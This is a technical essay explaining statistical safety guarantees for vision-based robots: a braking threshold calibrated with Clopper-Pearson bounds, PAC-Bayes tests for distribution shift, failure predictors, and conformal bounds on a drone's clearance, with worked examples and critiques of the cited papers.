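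Binning would solve SmolVLM2's problem, because the bins around 0.5 would have accuracy intervals near 92%. It would do little for Qwen, whose confidence is almost the same for every image. All the images would fall into one bin, and its interval would only estimate the model's overall accuracy.

### A threshold for braking

The problem is harder for a moving robot, because one wrong classification can cause a collision. In the second application, a robot follows a learned policy that steers towards a goal but sometimes hits furniture, and a backup policy can bring it to a stop. Park and colleagues call a state recoverable if the robot can take one more action under the learned policy and still brake safely afterwards. The first un-recoverable state is therefore the robot's last chance to brake safely, which it can still do there because the previous state was recoverable.

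If the robot knew its exact state, it could simulate its next moves to test whether that state is recoverable. With only a camera image, it relies on a network that gives the image a danger score between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the state is unrecoverable. The robot continues until the score reaches a threshold γ, then brakes. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal or has braked to a stop. A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary stops, so the aim is to find the highest γ at which the probability of an unsafe run is at most a chosen limit ξ. The robot's movements are deterministic in this model, so that probability is over the random starting state.

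The calibration data come from n simulated runs of the learned policy, from independent random starting states, with the braking rule switched off. For each run, the engineer records whether the robot reached an un-recoverable state. If it did, the engineer also keeps the camera image from the first such state, the last-chance image. These data give bounds on two unknown quantities:

- q, the probability that a run without the braking rule reaches an un-recoverable state;
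- m(γ), the probability that the network gives a last-chance image a score below γ, and so fails to trigger the brake.

Park and colleagues show that the probability of an unsafe run with the braking rule switched on is at most q × m(γ). They compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for q and m(γ), each with error probability δ/2, multiply the two upper limits, and choose the largest threshold γ for which the product is at most ξ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs and images, the probability of an unsafe run with this threshold is at most ξ.

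Suppose 14,000 of 20,000 calibration runs reach an un-recoverable state, and the engineer wants at most 10% of runs to be unsafe, with 99% confidence. The upper limit on q is 70.9%, so the upper limit on m(γ) must be at most 0.10/0.709, or 14.1%. With 14,000 last-chance images, the network can miss about 1,860 of them (13.3%) and stay within that limit. The engineer raises γ until the network misses that many.

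The paper is inconsistent about which image to keep. The main text and the description of the data collection use the image from the first unsafe state, but the proof uses the one from the first un-recoverable state. An engineer should follow the proof, because an image taken at the moment of collision shows only whether the network recognises danger when it is too late to brake. The engineer should also count every run that reaches an un-recoverable state, even if it doesn't end in a collision. Without the braking rule, the robot may pass through such a state and swerve around the obstacle. With the rule switched on, it might miss the last chance to brake in time, brake one step later and hit the obstacle. Counting only collisions would miss such runs and could set q too low.

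### From single images to whole runs

Adding up an image classifier's error rates over all the images in a run gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one error, but this union bound can be useless. If the network has a 1% chance of missing danger on each image and a run has 100 images, the bound is 100%.

The proof avoids this by considering only the image at each run's first un-recoverable state. If a run becomes unsafe with the braking rule switched on, it must have reached such a state, and the network must have scored the image there below γ, since otherwise the robot would have braked in time. The network must also have scored all the earlier images below γ, but the proof drops this condition, which can only make the bound larger. Each run has at most one first un-recoverable state, so the proof can add the probabilities for different time steps without counting any run twice.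 A run therefore contributes at most one possible fatal error, however long it is.

Using last-chance images also matters because confidence can become more or less reliable during a run. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They took the probability a policy assigned to its chosen action as its confidence that the task would succeed. In 500 simulated trials for each of several combinations of policy and task set, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. A policy could still be highly confident in its next action after an irreversible failure. A threshold calibrated on images from all stages of a run could therefore be wrong at the stage where mistakes do the most harm. Last-chance images come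 from those moments, in the proportions in which they occur.

### How stopping changes what the robot sees

The robot uses a braking rule in deployment, but the calibration runs had none. Each unnecessary stop ends a run early, so the robot sees last-chance images only in runs without an earlier stop. These images may differ from those in the calibration set.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs without the braking rule reach an unrecoverable state, 50 in dim corridors and 50 in bright rooms. The network misses five of the last-chance images from the corridors and 20 from the rooms, or 25 of 100 in total. It also gives a false alarm early in every dim corridor. With the braking rule on, the robot therefore stops in every corridor before it is in danger, and only the 50 runs in bright rooms reach a last-chance image. The network misses 20 of these 50 images, or 40%, compared with the 25% measured in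 calibration.

The braking rule stops some runs early, and this selects which runs reach the last-chance image. In the example, these images therefore have a different distribution with the rule than without it. The appendix to the paper states that the two distributions are the same, because the robot has followed the learned policy up to that point in both cases. Each run that gets that far is the same with or without the rule, but the appendix does not account for the runs that were stopped earlier.

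The final bound is still correct. If two runs start from the same state, one with the braking rule and one without, they are identical until the robot first brakes, because its movements are deterministic. If the run with the rule misses its last chance, the other run must therefore contain the same image with the same low score. So every unsafe run with the rule corresponds to a run without it that reaches an unrecoverable state and produces a missed last-chance image. Such runs have probability exactly q × m(γ). In the example, this product is 25 in 1,000, while the robot with the braking rule has at most 20 unsafe runs in 1,000. The share of missed images rose from 25% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached danger fell by half.

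This is also why the engineer should leave the braking rule off during calibration. Runs without the rule can be used to assess every threshold, whereas runs with it would depend on the threshold in force at the time and would not show what happens after a stop. However, the robot then has to crash many times, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Searching for the threshold

The engineer tries many thresholds on the same calibration data and keeps the most favourable one. This doesn't invalidate the statistical bound, because both m(γ) and its computed upper limit can only increase as γ rises. In other cases such selection can invalidate a bound, as it does when a team extends a test until the robot passes.

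Let γ₀ be a fixed threshold just above the point where q × m(γ) first exceeds ξ. If the search ends above γ₀, the computed bound is at most ξ where the search ends, and so also at most ξ at γ₀. But q × m(γ₀) exceeds ξ, so the bound at γ₀ is too low. Because γ₀ does not depend on the calibration data, the probability of this is at most δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for any risk that moves in one direction as the threshold changes. Park and colleagues use the step without justifying it.

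The argument does not work if a robot needs a limit on the error rate among the images it accepts. That rate can rise or fall as the threshold moves, because the number of accepted images changes along with the number of errors. To handle this, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides a 5% error probability equally among 315 candidate rules, which combine five ways to score an image, 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes. Certifying that a rule's error rate is at most 5% then takes 171 accepted images without a mistake, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance.

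With 250 calibration images, no threshold on two of the five scores could be certified to meet the 5% limit. With 1,000, using a score based on the spread of the network's probabilities led to 84.82% of the test images being accepted, of which 2.05% were misclassified. These results come from one network, trained once on small images in ten categories. Gogulapati also stresses that the certificate applies to the error rate over all accepted images, not to any single image.

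### The simulator experiment

Park and colleagues tested the braking rule in AI Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces in which a robot navigates using colour camera images and must avoid furniture. The learned policy that came with the simulator was safe in about 30% of runs. They trained the danger network on 500 runs of up to 100 steps and calibrated it on 20,000 more. They set the limit on unsafe runs at 10%, with 99% confidence.

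They compared their threshold with three others. One came from the same procedure but used the observed rates instead of the upper limits (histogram binning), another fixed γ at 0.5, and the third set γ equal to the limit ξ.

| Threshold | Safety in the experiment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson bounds | Met the required rate | Yes |
| Observed rates only | Met the required rate | No |
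| γ = 0.5 | Missed the required rate | No |
| γ = ξ | Missed the required rate when ξ was 3% | No |

The robot reached its goal less often with the Clopper-Pearson threshold, and Park and colleagues attribute this to the learned policy. If most runs would end in a collision, a rule that prevents collisions has to stop most of them. Adding calibration runs moved the safety rate closer to the required minimum, because tighter bounds allow a higher threshold.

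The method based on observed rates performed about as well as the one based on bounds, as expected with so much data. In the calculation above, with 14,000 last-chance images, the bounds allow the network to miss 13.3% of them, and the observed rates allow 14.3%. This small difference matters because a threshold that puts the estimated rate exactly at the limit leaves the true rate above the limit in roughly half of all calibrations, though only slightly above it when the calibration set is this large.

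This method is also easier to apply to a policy that often fails, because each failure supplies a last-chance image. Suppose that three of the drone team's 200 flights had reached an unrecoverable state, and that the network had flagged all three images. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 4.8% for q and 77% for the probability of a miss, so the bound on unsafe flights is 3.7%. The three failures alone, without any network, gave a bound of 3.8%. Even a perfect record on three images is very weak evidence that the network works. The team could lower the bound to about 3.1% by using one-sided limits, but lowering it much further would require many more dangerous flights.

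### When the calibration no longer applies

Both theorems assume that the conditions of use match the calibration data, so Park and colleagues explicitly exclude images altered to fool the network and changes in the mix of images, though they suggest that reweighting the calibration data might correct for the latter. They also leave aside the difference between the simulator and the real world, so the 10% limit applies to runs in simulated rooms.

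For the braking rule, "the same distribution" covers the starting states, the rooms, the camera and the learned policy. If the team retrains the policy to hit less furniture, the robot will approach obstacles along different paths, and the old last-chance images will no longer come from the same distribution as the new ones. The team must then collect new calibration runs, even if the danger network is unchanged. Changing only the threshold γ does not require new runs, because the comparison between runs with and without the braking rule works for every value of γ.

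The guarantee for bins is more likely to fail in a moving robot. It applies to the next image drawn from D, but a robot's successive images are nearly identical, and its decisions affect which images it sees next. A robot that turns away from every doorway it classifies with low confidence will see fewer doorways than the calibration set contained. The accuracy within a bin may then change even though the rooms and the network are the same. The braking rule is protected by a comparison of paired runs, but the theorem for bins has no equivalent.

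## Testing whether a deployed robot performs worse than in training

A bound from test runs holds only while the conditions of use match those of the tests. Farid and colleagues use a robot's own results to detect when conditions have changed. They first bound the robot's average performance under training conditions, then record how it performs in its first few runs after deployment. If it does much worse than the bound allows, they declare a distribution shift. They presented the method at a conference in 2021, and an extended version adds a second test that can establish that performance has not fallen.

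*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the effects of a shift into changes in the robot's data, such as the states it visits, and changes in its performance, such as its success rate. Repainting a room changes every camera image, but a drone that ignores colour will fly just as well. Farid and colleagues count a shift only if it raises the robot's expected cost, so they would not count this repainting or a move to emptier rooms.

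Each sample consists of an environment and the cost of a single run in it, which is between 0 and 1. The robot must be able to measure this cost after the run, for example from the smallest distance its depth sensor reported. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the expected cost is the failure probability. The m training environments are independent draws from a distribution D, and the n deployment environments are independent draws from a distribution D′.

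### A bound from the training environments

The average cost in training is too optimistic, as is a Clopper-Pearson bound computed from the same results, because training selected the policy for doing well in those environments. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this by adding a margin that grows with how much the training data influenced the choice of policy.

Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, P₀. Training turns it into a second distribution, the posterior, P, which favours policies that did well. The engineer then draws one policy from P and keeps it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments and the draw of the policy, its expected cost c under D satisfies

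c ≤ ĉ + √( [D₂ + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m ),

where ĉ is its average cost in the m training environments. The term D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the logarithm of the average of (P/P₀)² over policies drawn from the prior. If training changes nothing, D₂ is 0. If training narrows the prior evenly to a quarter of its policies, D₂ is ln 4, or 1.4, and if it narrows the prior to one policy in a million, D₂ is 13.8. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not wrong.

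Most PAC-Bayes bounds cover the average cost of all the policies in the posterior. To compare that average with the cost in deployment, a team would have to run many policies in the new environments. Farid and colleagues use a newer "derandomised" bound, which covers the single policy the robot runs.

Their first example is a robot arm that picks up mugs, trained in a simulator on 500 mugs. They report an upper bound of 0.1 on its failure probability, with δ = 0.01. The printed formula gives at least 0.14 for 500 environments, even with no failures in training and no divergence, so the 0.1 may be rounded. Both values lead to the same decisions in the five-trial example below.

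### Two tests and three answers

The first null hypothesis is that the expected cost in deployment is no higher than in training. Let U be the PAC-Bayes upper bound, and let τ be the amount by which the average cost of the n deployment runs exceeds U (or 0 if it does not). The p-value is then at most

exp(−2nτ²).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If U is correct and the null hypothesis is true, the expected cost in deployment is at most U. So if the average exceeds U by τ, it exceeds its expected value by at least τ, which happens with probability at most exp(−2nτ²).

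With U = 0.1, three failures in five trials give τ = 0.5 and a p-value of at most 0.082, so the team can't decide at the 5% level. Four failures give τ = 0.7 and a p-value of at most 0.007, so the team declares a shift.

For pass-or-fail costs, the exact binomial calculation is much sharper. A robot that fails 10% of the time has a probability of 0.009 of failing three or more of five trials, so three failures are enough to detect worse performance.

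The second null hypothesis is that the expected cost is higher in deployment than in training. The team rejects it if the average cost falls far enough below L, a PAC-Bayes lower bound on the training cost. The p-value formula is the same, except that τ is now the shortfall below L. The two tests together have three possible results: performance is worse ("out of distribution"), performance is no worse ("within distribution"), or unknown. The first two cannot occur together, because an average cost cannot be both above U and below L.

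A good robot will rarely get the second answer. If U is 0.1, L cannot exceed 0.1, so the shortfall is at most 0.1 even if the robot never fails. Reaching the 5% level then takes at least 150 trials without a failure.

The companion method puts a confidence limit on the increase in expected cost. With total probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over the training environments, the policy and the deployment environments, the increase is at least

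(average deployment cost) − U − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).

The team declares a shift if this number is positive. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, four failures in five trials show that the failure probability has risen by at least 0.13. Three failures give −0.07, so the test is inconclusive.

The p-value and interval methods are the same rule, because the p-value bound falls to α exactly when τ reaches √(ln(1/α)/2n), which is the interval method's margin when δ′ = α. The p-value method therefore also has a guaranteed error rate, α + δ, although Farid and colleagues credit only the interval method with guaranteed error rates. The p-value method seems marginally more sensitive in their experiments because its settings there, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, allow a total error of 6%, compared with 5% for the interval method.

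### Mugs, bowls and a drone in the wind

In training, the mugs stood within a 10 cm square. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps and ran 20 sets of ten trials at each step in simulation. They detected a shift at widths of 40 cm and 50 cm in simulation, but only at 50 cm with ten mugs on a real arm. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, four trials were enough to detect a shift in simulation and three were enough on the real arm. They detected no shift when they used new mugs in the original positions.

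The third-trial result also suggests that the bound was nearer 0.14 than 0.1. With a bound of exactly 0.1, the rule would have been triggered by two failures in a row but not by two failures in three trials.

In the second example, a small drone uses a depth image to choose one of several recorded manoeuvres to avoid a field of obstacles. Its cost rises from 0 to 1 as its smallest distance from an obstacle falls from a set threshold to zero. Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and the posterior on a different 10,000, because the prior may not depend on the data used in the bound. They then drew 2,000 sets of ten environments at each of several levels of difficulty. Neither method detected a shift where the cost had not risen, or ruled one out where it had. When the change in cost was small, the methods usually returned "unknown".

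They compared these results with two popular detectors, MSP and MaxLogit, which flag inputs on which a neural network's output is unusually weak or uncertain. In one test, each environment had four randomly placed obstacles instead of the nine in training, and the drone's expected cost was almost unchanged. MSP flagged 100% of the sets and MaxLogit 98.6%, while the cost-based methods flagged 0.1%.

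This comparison is a little unfair to the two detectors, because the environments were different and the detectors are designed to report that. They also caught more of the small changes that did harm the drone. But they have no guaranteed false alarm rate, and their rate exceeded 5% even on new environments from the training distribution.

The cost-based methods can also detect changes, such as wind, that do not appear in a depth image and that a detector examining only the network's output would therefore miss. Farid and colleagues flew the real drone in wind of up to about 5 m/s from a fan, with ten flights per setting. Both cost-based methods detected a shift at the highest fan speed. Neither detected one in still air, so the move from simulation to hardware had not made the drone measurably worse.

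When the gaps between obstacles were narrower, the average cost exceeded the bound by 0.29, which gives a p-value of at most 0.19. With ten flights, a significant result at the 5% level requires an excess of 0.39, so the answer was "unknown" even though the drone had done much worse than the bound.

### What the error rates cover

The guarantee has separate error probabilities for training and deployment. δ covers the training environments and the draw of the policy, and α or δ′ covers the deployment runs. An unlucky training set makes U too low, and every later test of that robot uses the same wrong bound. If U were 0.10 and the true training cost were 0.15, a test of 1,000 pass-or-fail runs would declare a shift about 85% of the time even if conditions had not changed. More deployment runs make this false alarm more likely. If a company puts one policy on a thousand robots, there is a 1%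 chance that the bound is wrong for all of them.

The guarantee also limits how often a test declares a shift when performance has not fallen. It does not limit the probability that a declared shift is false. If real deteriorations are rare, most declared shifts can be false even with a false alarm rate of 5%. Farid and colleagues claim the guarantee does limit this probability in a remark on their interval method, and the theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* by Snyder and colleagues reverses the conditional probability in the same way.

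"Unknown" does not count as an error in either direction. The paper defines the false negative rate as the probability of declaring that performance is no worse when it is worse, so a test that always returned "unknown" would have a false negative rate of zero but be useless. With U = 0.1 and ten pass-or-fail trials, the team needs five failures to declare a shift. This happens 62% of the time if the failure probability has risen to 50%, but only 3% of the time if it has doubled to 20%.

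A team can adjust the allowed error rates. For safety-critical uses, Farid and colleagues suggest allowing false alarms up to 90% of the time and false negatives up to 10%. This lowers the excess cost needed to declare a shift after ten trials from 0.40 to 0.08. The team could also refuse to operate the robot until the second test has ruled out a deterioration. The false negative bound would then apply to the decision to operate, but a robot with a 10% failure rate might need hundreds of successful trials before it could start work.

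### Checking after every run

Farid and colleagues plot their measures after each attempted grasp and report the trial at which each measure crossed the threshold. Their theorems cover a single test after a fixed number of trials, and they leave the online setting to future work. Checking the measures after every trial is a form of optional stopping, which can raise the false alarm rate.

In the grasping example, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality hides the problem with checking after every trial. A robot that fails 10% of the time has only about a 1.4% chance of crossing the 5% threshold during the first ten trials. If the team switched to the sharper binomial calculation and still checked after every trial, that chance would exceed 5% by the eighth trial.

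The betting approach from sequential testing lets the team test for a shift after every run. For U = 0.1, the team could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each run by 1 + 5 × (cost − 0.1). A failure multiplies the stake by 5.5 and a success by 0.5. If the expected cost is at most 0.1, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three failures in five runs bring it to about 42, which is enough to declare a shift where the Hoeffding calculation was inconclusive. However, early successes make a later decline harder to detect. After ten successes the stake is about 0.001, and it would take six failures in a row to reach 20.

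Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, develop a monitor that a team can check at any time. They extend a 2022 scheme by Podkopaev and Ramdas that computes an upper bound on the expected loss under normal conditions, with error probability δ_S, and a lower bound on the average expected loss since deployment, with error probability δ_T. The lower bound holds simultaneously at all times. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If performance never deteriorates by more than the tolerance, the probability of any alarm during deployment is at most δ_S + δ_T. The interval method of Farid and colleagues also splits its error probability into two parts, but it requires a fixed number of trials.

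The extension reduces the need to check results by hand. At each time step of the main experiments, the monitor received one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the monitor uses the labelled examples to estimate and subtract the error in those predictions. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions make it noisier. For a robot, a person might judge one run in 16 and a vision model the rest.

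Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the inputs of an image classifier, and its average loss passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and the earlier scheme at about step 800, while a monitor without any labels never raised it. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 and the earlier scheme at about step 530. The improvement over the earlier scheme is small compared with the remaining delay. They set the allowed false alarm probability at 25%, which is high for a safety monitor. They name robotics as an area for future work, so the monitor's performance on robots is unknown.

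Part of the delay occurs because Zhang and colleagues monitor the average risk since deployment, which changes slowly after a long good period. If a robot fails in 10% of its first 1,000 runs and 50% of those that follow, its expected average failure rate takes another 143 runs to pass 15%. They chose the average to detect persistent deterioration, and they cite several methods, including one from 2025, that monitor the current risk instead.

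A moving window reacts faster, but only with a suitable threshold. The deployment guidelines in *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test suite for industrial robot arms, recommend tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning after a 5% decline and a critical alarm after 10%. The guidelines give no error rate for these thresholds. If the declines are in percentage points, a robot with a constant 90% success rate has a 7% chance of triggering the warning in any given window, and a 53% chance of triggering it at least once in ten separate windows. The chance of a critical alarm is 0.2% per window. Badithela and colleagues make the related criticism that robotics research typically relies on statistical tests that are valid only for large samples, although hardware budgets are often too small for such samples.

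A team that can still run the robot in its original conditions does not need the PAC-Bayes bound. It can run the same policy in both settings in turn and test whether the old setting gives better results, which Snyder and colleagues list as a use of N-SCORE, their sequential method for comparing average scores. This avoids the looseness of a training bound but requires more runs. With a fixed bet of half the stake, the team needs at least eight pairs of runs before it can declare that performance is worse, compared with the three or four bowls in the grasping experiment.

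### Predicting a failure before it happens

All these tests detect a deterioration only after the robot has performed badly several times. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions could use predicted costs instead. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) moves toward this for self-driving cars, with a monitor that checks for wrong predictions of other road users' movements and responds only to those that would harm the car's own plan.

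In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid and colleagues train a neural network to predict failures during a run from the robot's recent camera images. The robot can then stop or ask for help. The method works with any black-box policy. It assumes that the deployment environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so it does not replace a test for distribution shift.

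The network makes a new prediction at every time step, but the paper counts at most one error per run, so each run is one sample. A false negative is a run that fails without any earlier warning, and a false positive is a run that would have succeeded but had at least one warning.

The guarantee is again a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments, the expected error is at most the training error plus

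√( [KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N ),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The expected error is an average over new environments and over predictors drawn from the posterior.

Farid and colleagues tested a drone among scattered obstacles, and again with extra obstacles hidden behind the first ones. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning has to come ten images before a collision. They also tested three grasping policies of different quality on a robot arm.

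| Setting | Runs that fail without a predictor (simulation) | Upper bound on prediction error | Prediction error in simulation | Prediction errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
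| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are within about three percentage points of the errors in simulation, which is close for a guarantee about a neural network. There were too few hardware trials to add much evidence. Four errors in 30 trials is 13.3%, slightly above the bound for the middle policy, but a predictor with an error of exactly 13% would make 3.9 errors on average. The bound also applies only to simulated environments, because Farid and colleagues drew their samples from those.

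None of the drone's crashes came from a failure that the predictor missed. To check each warning, the team flew the same course again without the predictor. They found two true failures among the scattered obstacles and nine among the hidden ones, and the predictor had caught them all. By the Clopper-Pearson calculation, we can be 95% confident that the predictor misses at most 28% of failures among hidden obstacles, but only that it misses at most 78% among scattered ones.

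The drone tests also used one fixed predictor per setting, chosen for its low guaranteed error. The theorem's guarantee applies to the average over predictors drawn from the posterior, so it does not strictly apply to a single one. In the grasping tests, the team drew predictors at random, as the theorem assumes.

### When failures are rare

A failure predictor can have a low overall error and still be useless. If 1.5% of flights fail, a predictor that never gives a warning has an error of only 1.5%, but it misses every failure. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which no amount of data fixes this. The true state is the sum of a visible part and an equally large hidden part, and the run fails if the sum passes a threshold. When at most 12.5% of runs fail, the predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts a failure.

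They address this by bounding a weighted sum of the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successful runs in which it gives a warning. The weights let the engineer decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm, regardless of how common failures are. Putting all the weight on one rate bounds that rate alone. In the drone and grasping experiments, the rates in simulation stayed close to these bounds across a range of weights.

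These bounds need far more data when failures are rare. To bound the share of missed failures, the theorem divides the PAC-Bayes margin by a lower bound on the failure probability. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is at least 2.2 percentage points for the overall error. For missed failures, it becomes 9 points if a quarter of runs fail and 148 points if 1.5% fail, which is too large to give any bound. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are not useful for policies with a success rate of, say, 99.9% without many more samples or further assumptions.

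Their formula does not support their remark that a fixed number of failures in the data is enough for a given confidence level. One of its two terms depends mainly on the number of failures, but the other also grows as failures become rarer. With 2,500 failures, the second term is at least 9 points if they come from 10,000 runs, and at least 48 points if they come from 250,000.

When failures are rare, freezing the predictor and testing it on new runs takes fewer runs than a PAC-Bayes guarantee. Given the number of failures, the number the predictor misses then follows a binomial distribution. If it catches all 29 failures in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of failures. At a failure rate of 1.5%, collecting 29 failures takes about 1,900 flights. PAC-Bayes would need about 2.8 million environments for its margin alone to fall to 10 percentage points. It can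 use the same environments to train and certify the predictor, but this advantage matters less when certification needs so many of them.

Farid and colleagues compare their method with conformal prediction, which other researchers had already used to build failure predictors. Conformal prediction needs fewer samples, since its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, and it requires only exchangeable data. But its basic guarantee holds only on average over the datasets the team might have collected. In the example with the hidden state, the conformal predictors met the 5% error target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. A team with one dataset cannot tell whether its predictor is one of these. With PAC-Bayes, the team chooses δ to limit the chance that its dataset produces such a predictor.

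They add that a version of conformal prediction with such a guarantee is computationally intractable except in very simple settings, but this is too pessimistic. If the team holds back a calibration set, a slightly stricter threshold gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of that set, with almost no extra computation.

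## Bounding the next run with conformal inference

Conformal inference uses the robustness value of each run, not just whether it failed. This lets the drone team state a distance that the next flight will probably keep from every obstacle, as well as a limit on how often flights fail.

Each sample is still one complete run. The team gives every run a nonconformity score, which is higher for worse outcomes. For a system that stays the same from run to run, the negative of the robustness value works well, so a flight with a robustness value of 0.3 has a score of −0.3. The 200 flights form the calibration set. The team must choose the scoring formula without looking at these flights, because a formula tuned to them would tend to give them lower scores than the next flight.

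### The rank argument

Suppose the team has k calibration scores and a new run will add one more. If the k + 1 runs are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is then as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability 1/(k + 1), so

P(the new score is among the r smallest of all k + 1) = r/(k + 1).

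The team doesn't know the new score yet, so it needs to express this event using the calibration scores alone. Let S(r) be the rth smallest calibration score. If the new score is below S(r), at most r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is r or lower. If the new score is above S(r), at least r calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is r + 1 or higher. The two events are therefore the same, which gives

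P(new score ≤ S(r)) = r/(k + 1).

To make this probability at least 1 − δ, the team takes the smallest whole number r that is large enough:

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here δ is the chance that the next run turns out worse than the bound. If some scores are equal, the team can imagine breaking the ties by lot. A new score with rank r or lower still cannot exceed S(r), so the probability is at least r/(k + 1), and may be higher.

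The proof does not use the drone's equations, the number of variables in its state or the shape of the score distribution. In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues describe the same calculation as adding an infinite score to the k calibration scores and taking the 1 − δ quantile of the enlarged set. The infinite score stands in for the unknown new one. They also note that rounding up adds little to the probability, which exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(k + 1) when the scores are continuous.

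For δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs. With 18, there are 19 scores including the new one, and the new one is the largest with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. Even the worst calibration score is therefore too low to serve as a 95% bound, and the formula asks for the 19th smallest of 18 scores. The only valid bound is infinity. With 19 runs, the chance that the new score is the largest is 1/20, exactly 5%, so the worst calibration score works. In general, r must be no larger than k, which requires

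k ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

A 99% bound needs 99 runs and a 99.9% bound needs 999.

### What the 95% averages over

For the drone, k = 200 and δ = 0.05 give a rank of ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈190.95⌉ = 191. The 191st smallest score is the tenth largest, and it belongs to the flight with the tenth lowest robustness value, 0.12 m. The team can say that, with probability at least 95%, the next flight will have a robustness value of at least 0.12 m and so stay at least 0.62 m from every obstacle.

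This probability is taken over the random draw of all 201 flights, which is what marginal coverage means. If a thousand teams each fly 200 calibration flights, compute their own bound and then make one more flight, about 950 of the extra flights will do at least as well as their own team's bound. If one team computes a single bound and makes a thousand more flights, the number that meet it may not be close to 950. A team whose 200 flights happened to go unusually well has set its bound too high, and that bound applies to all its later flights.

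To check marginal coverage by experiment, an engineer must therefore draw a new calibration set each time. Lindemann and colleagues did this for a simulated robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. The score was the larger of the two location errors, and each of 500 repetitions used a new calibration set and a new test case. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, the test error fell within the 95% bound in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of repetitions. The 94.7% result is below 95%, but such results vary by about one percentage point by chance.

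### Coverage for the flights already made

A team has only one calibration set and wants to know how well its own bound will perform. The coverage of the bound is the probability that a new flight satisfies the bound, given the team's 200 calibration flights. This probability is fixed for each team but varies between teams.

The coverage varies in a way that follows from the uniform random numbers behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. Each score can be replaced by the probability that a new run scores at or below it. If the scores are continuous and the runs are i.i.d., these 200 probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the bound at rank r is the rth smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(r, 201 − r) distribution. At rank 191 this is Beta(191, 10), with a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

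About 45% of teams therefore have a bound with coverage below 95%, and nearly 4% have one with coverage below 92%. More calibration flights narrow the spread, and with 1,000 the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that methods with a separate calibration set come close to the desired coverage with high probability over the draw of that set.

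Being close may not be enough for a safety claim. If the team wants its own bound to have a coverage of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, it can use a higher rank. The coverage at rank r is below 95% only if at least r of the 200 random numbers are below 0.95, which leaves at most 200 − r above it. The chance of this is a binomial tail:

P(coverage < 95%) = P(at most 200 − r successes in 200 trials, each with probability 5%).

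Coppola and Mazo state this result for any calibration size and any target coverage, and credit it to a 2012 paper by Vovk. They call the guarantee "training-conditional", although the data it depends on are those of the calibration set. For the drone, it gives the following choices:

| Rank | Bound on the next robustness value | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
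| 191 | 0.12 m | 95.0% | 45% |
| 195 | 0.06 m | 97.0% | 6.2% |
| 196 | 0.05 m | 97.5% | 2.6% |
| 197 | 0.03 m | 98.0% | 0.9% |

Rank 196 is the lowest that keeps the last column under 5%. Moving from rank 191 to rank 196 lowers the bound by 7 cm, but it lets the team say with 95% confidence that, for its own calibration set, at least 95% of future flights will have a robustness value of 0.05 or more. The 95% confidence is over the random draw of the 200 calibration flights, while the 95% of future flights is the probability for a new flight once those 200 are fixed.

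The stronger guarantee also raises the minimum number of runs from 19 to 59. If the team uses the worst of k scores as its bound, the coverage is below 95% with probability 0.95^k. This probability is 38% for 19 runs and first falls below 5% at 59 runs, which is also the minimum number of runs for testing a 5% failure rate. The 40 extra runs give the team a guarantee for its own data instead of an average over all teams.

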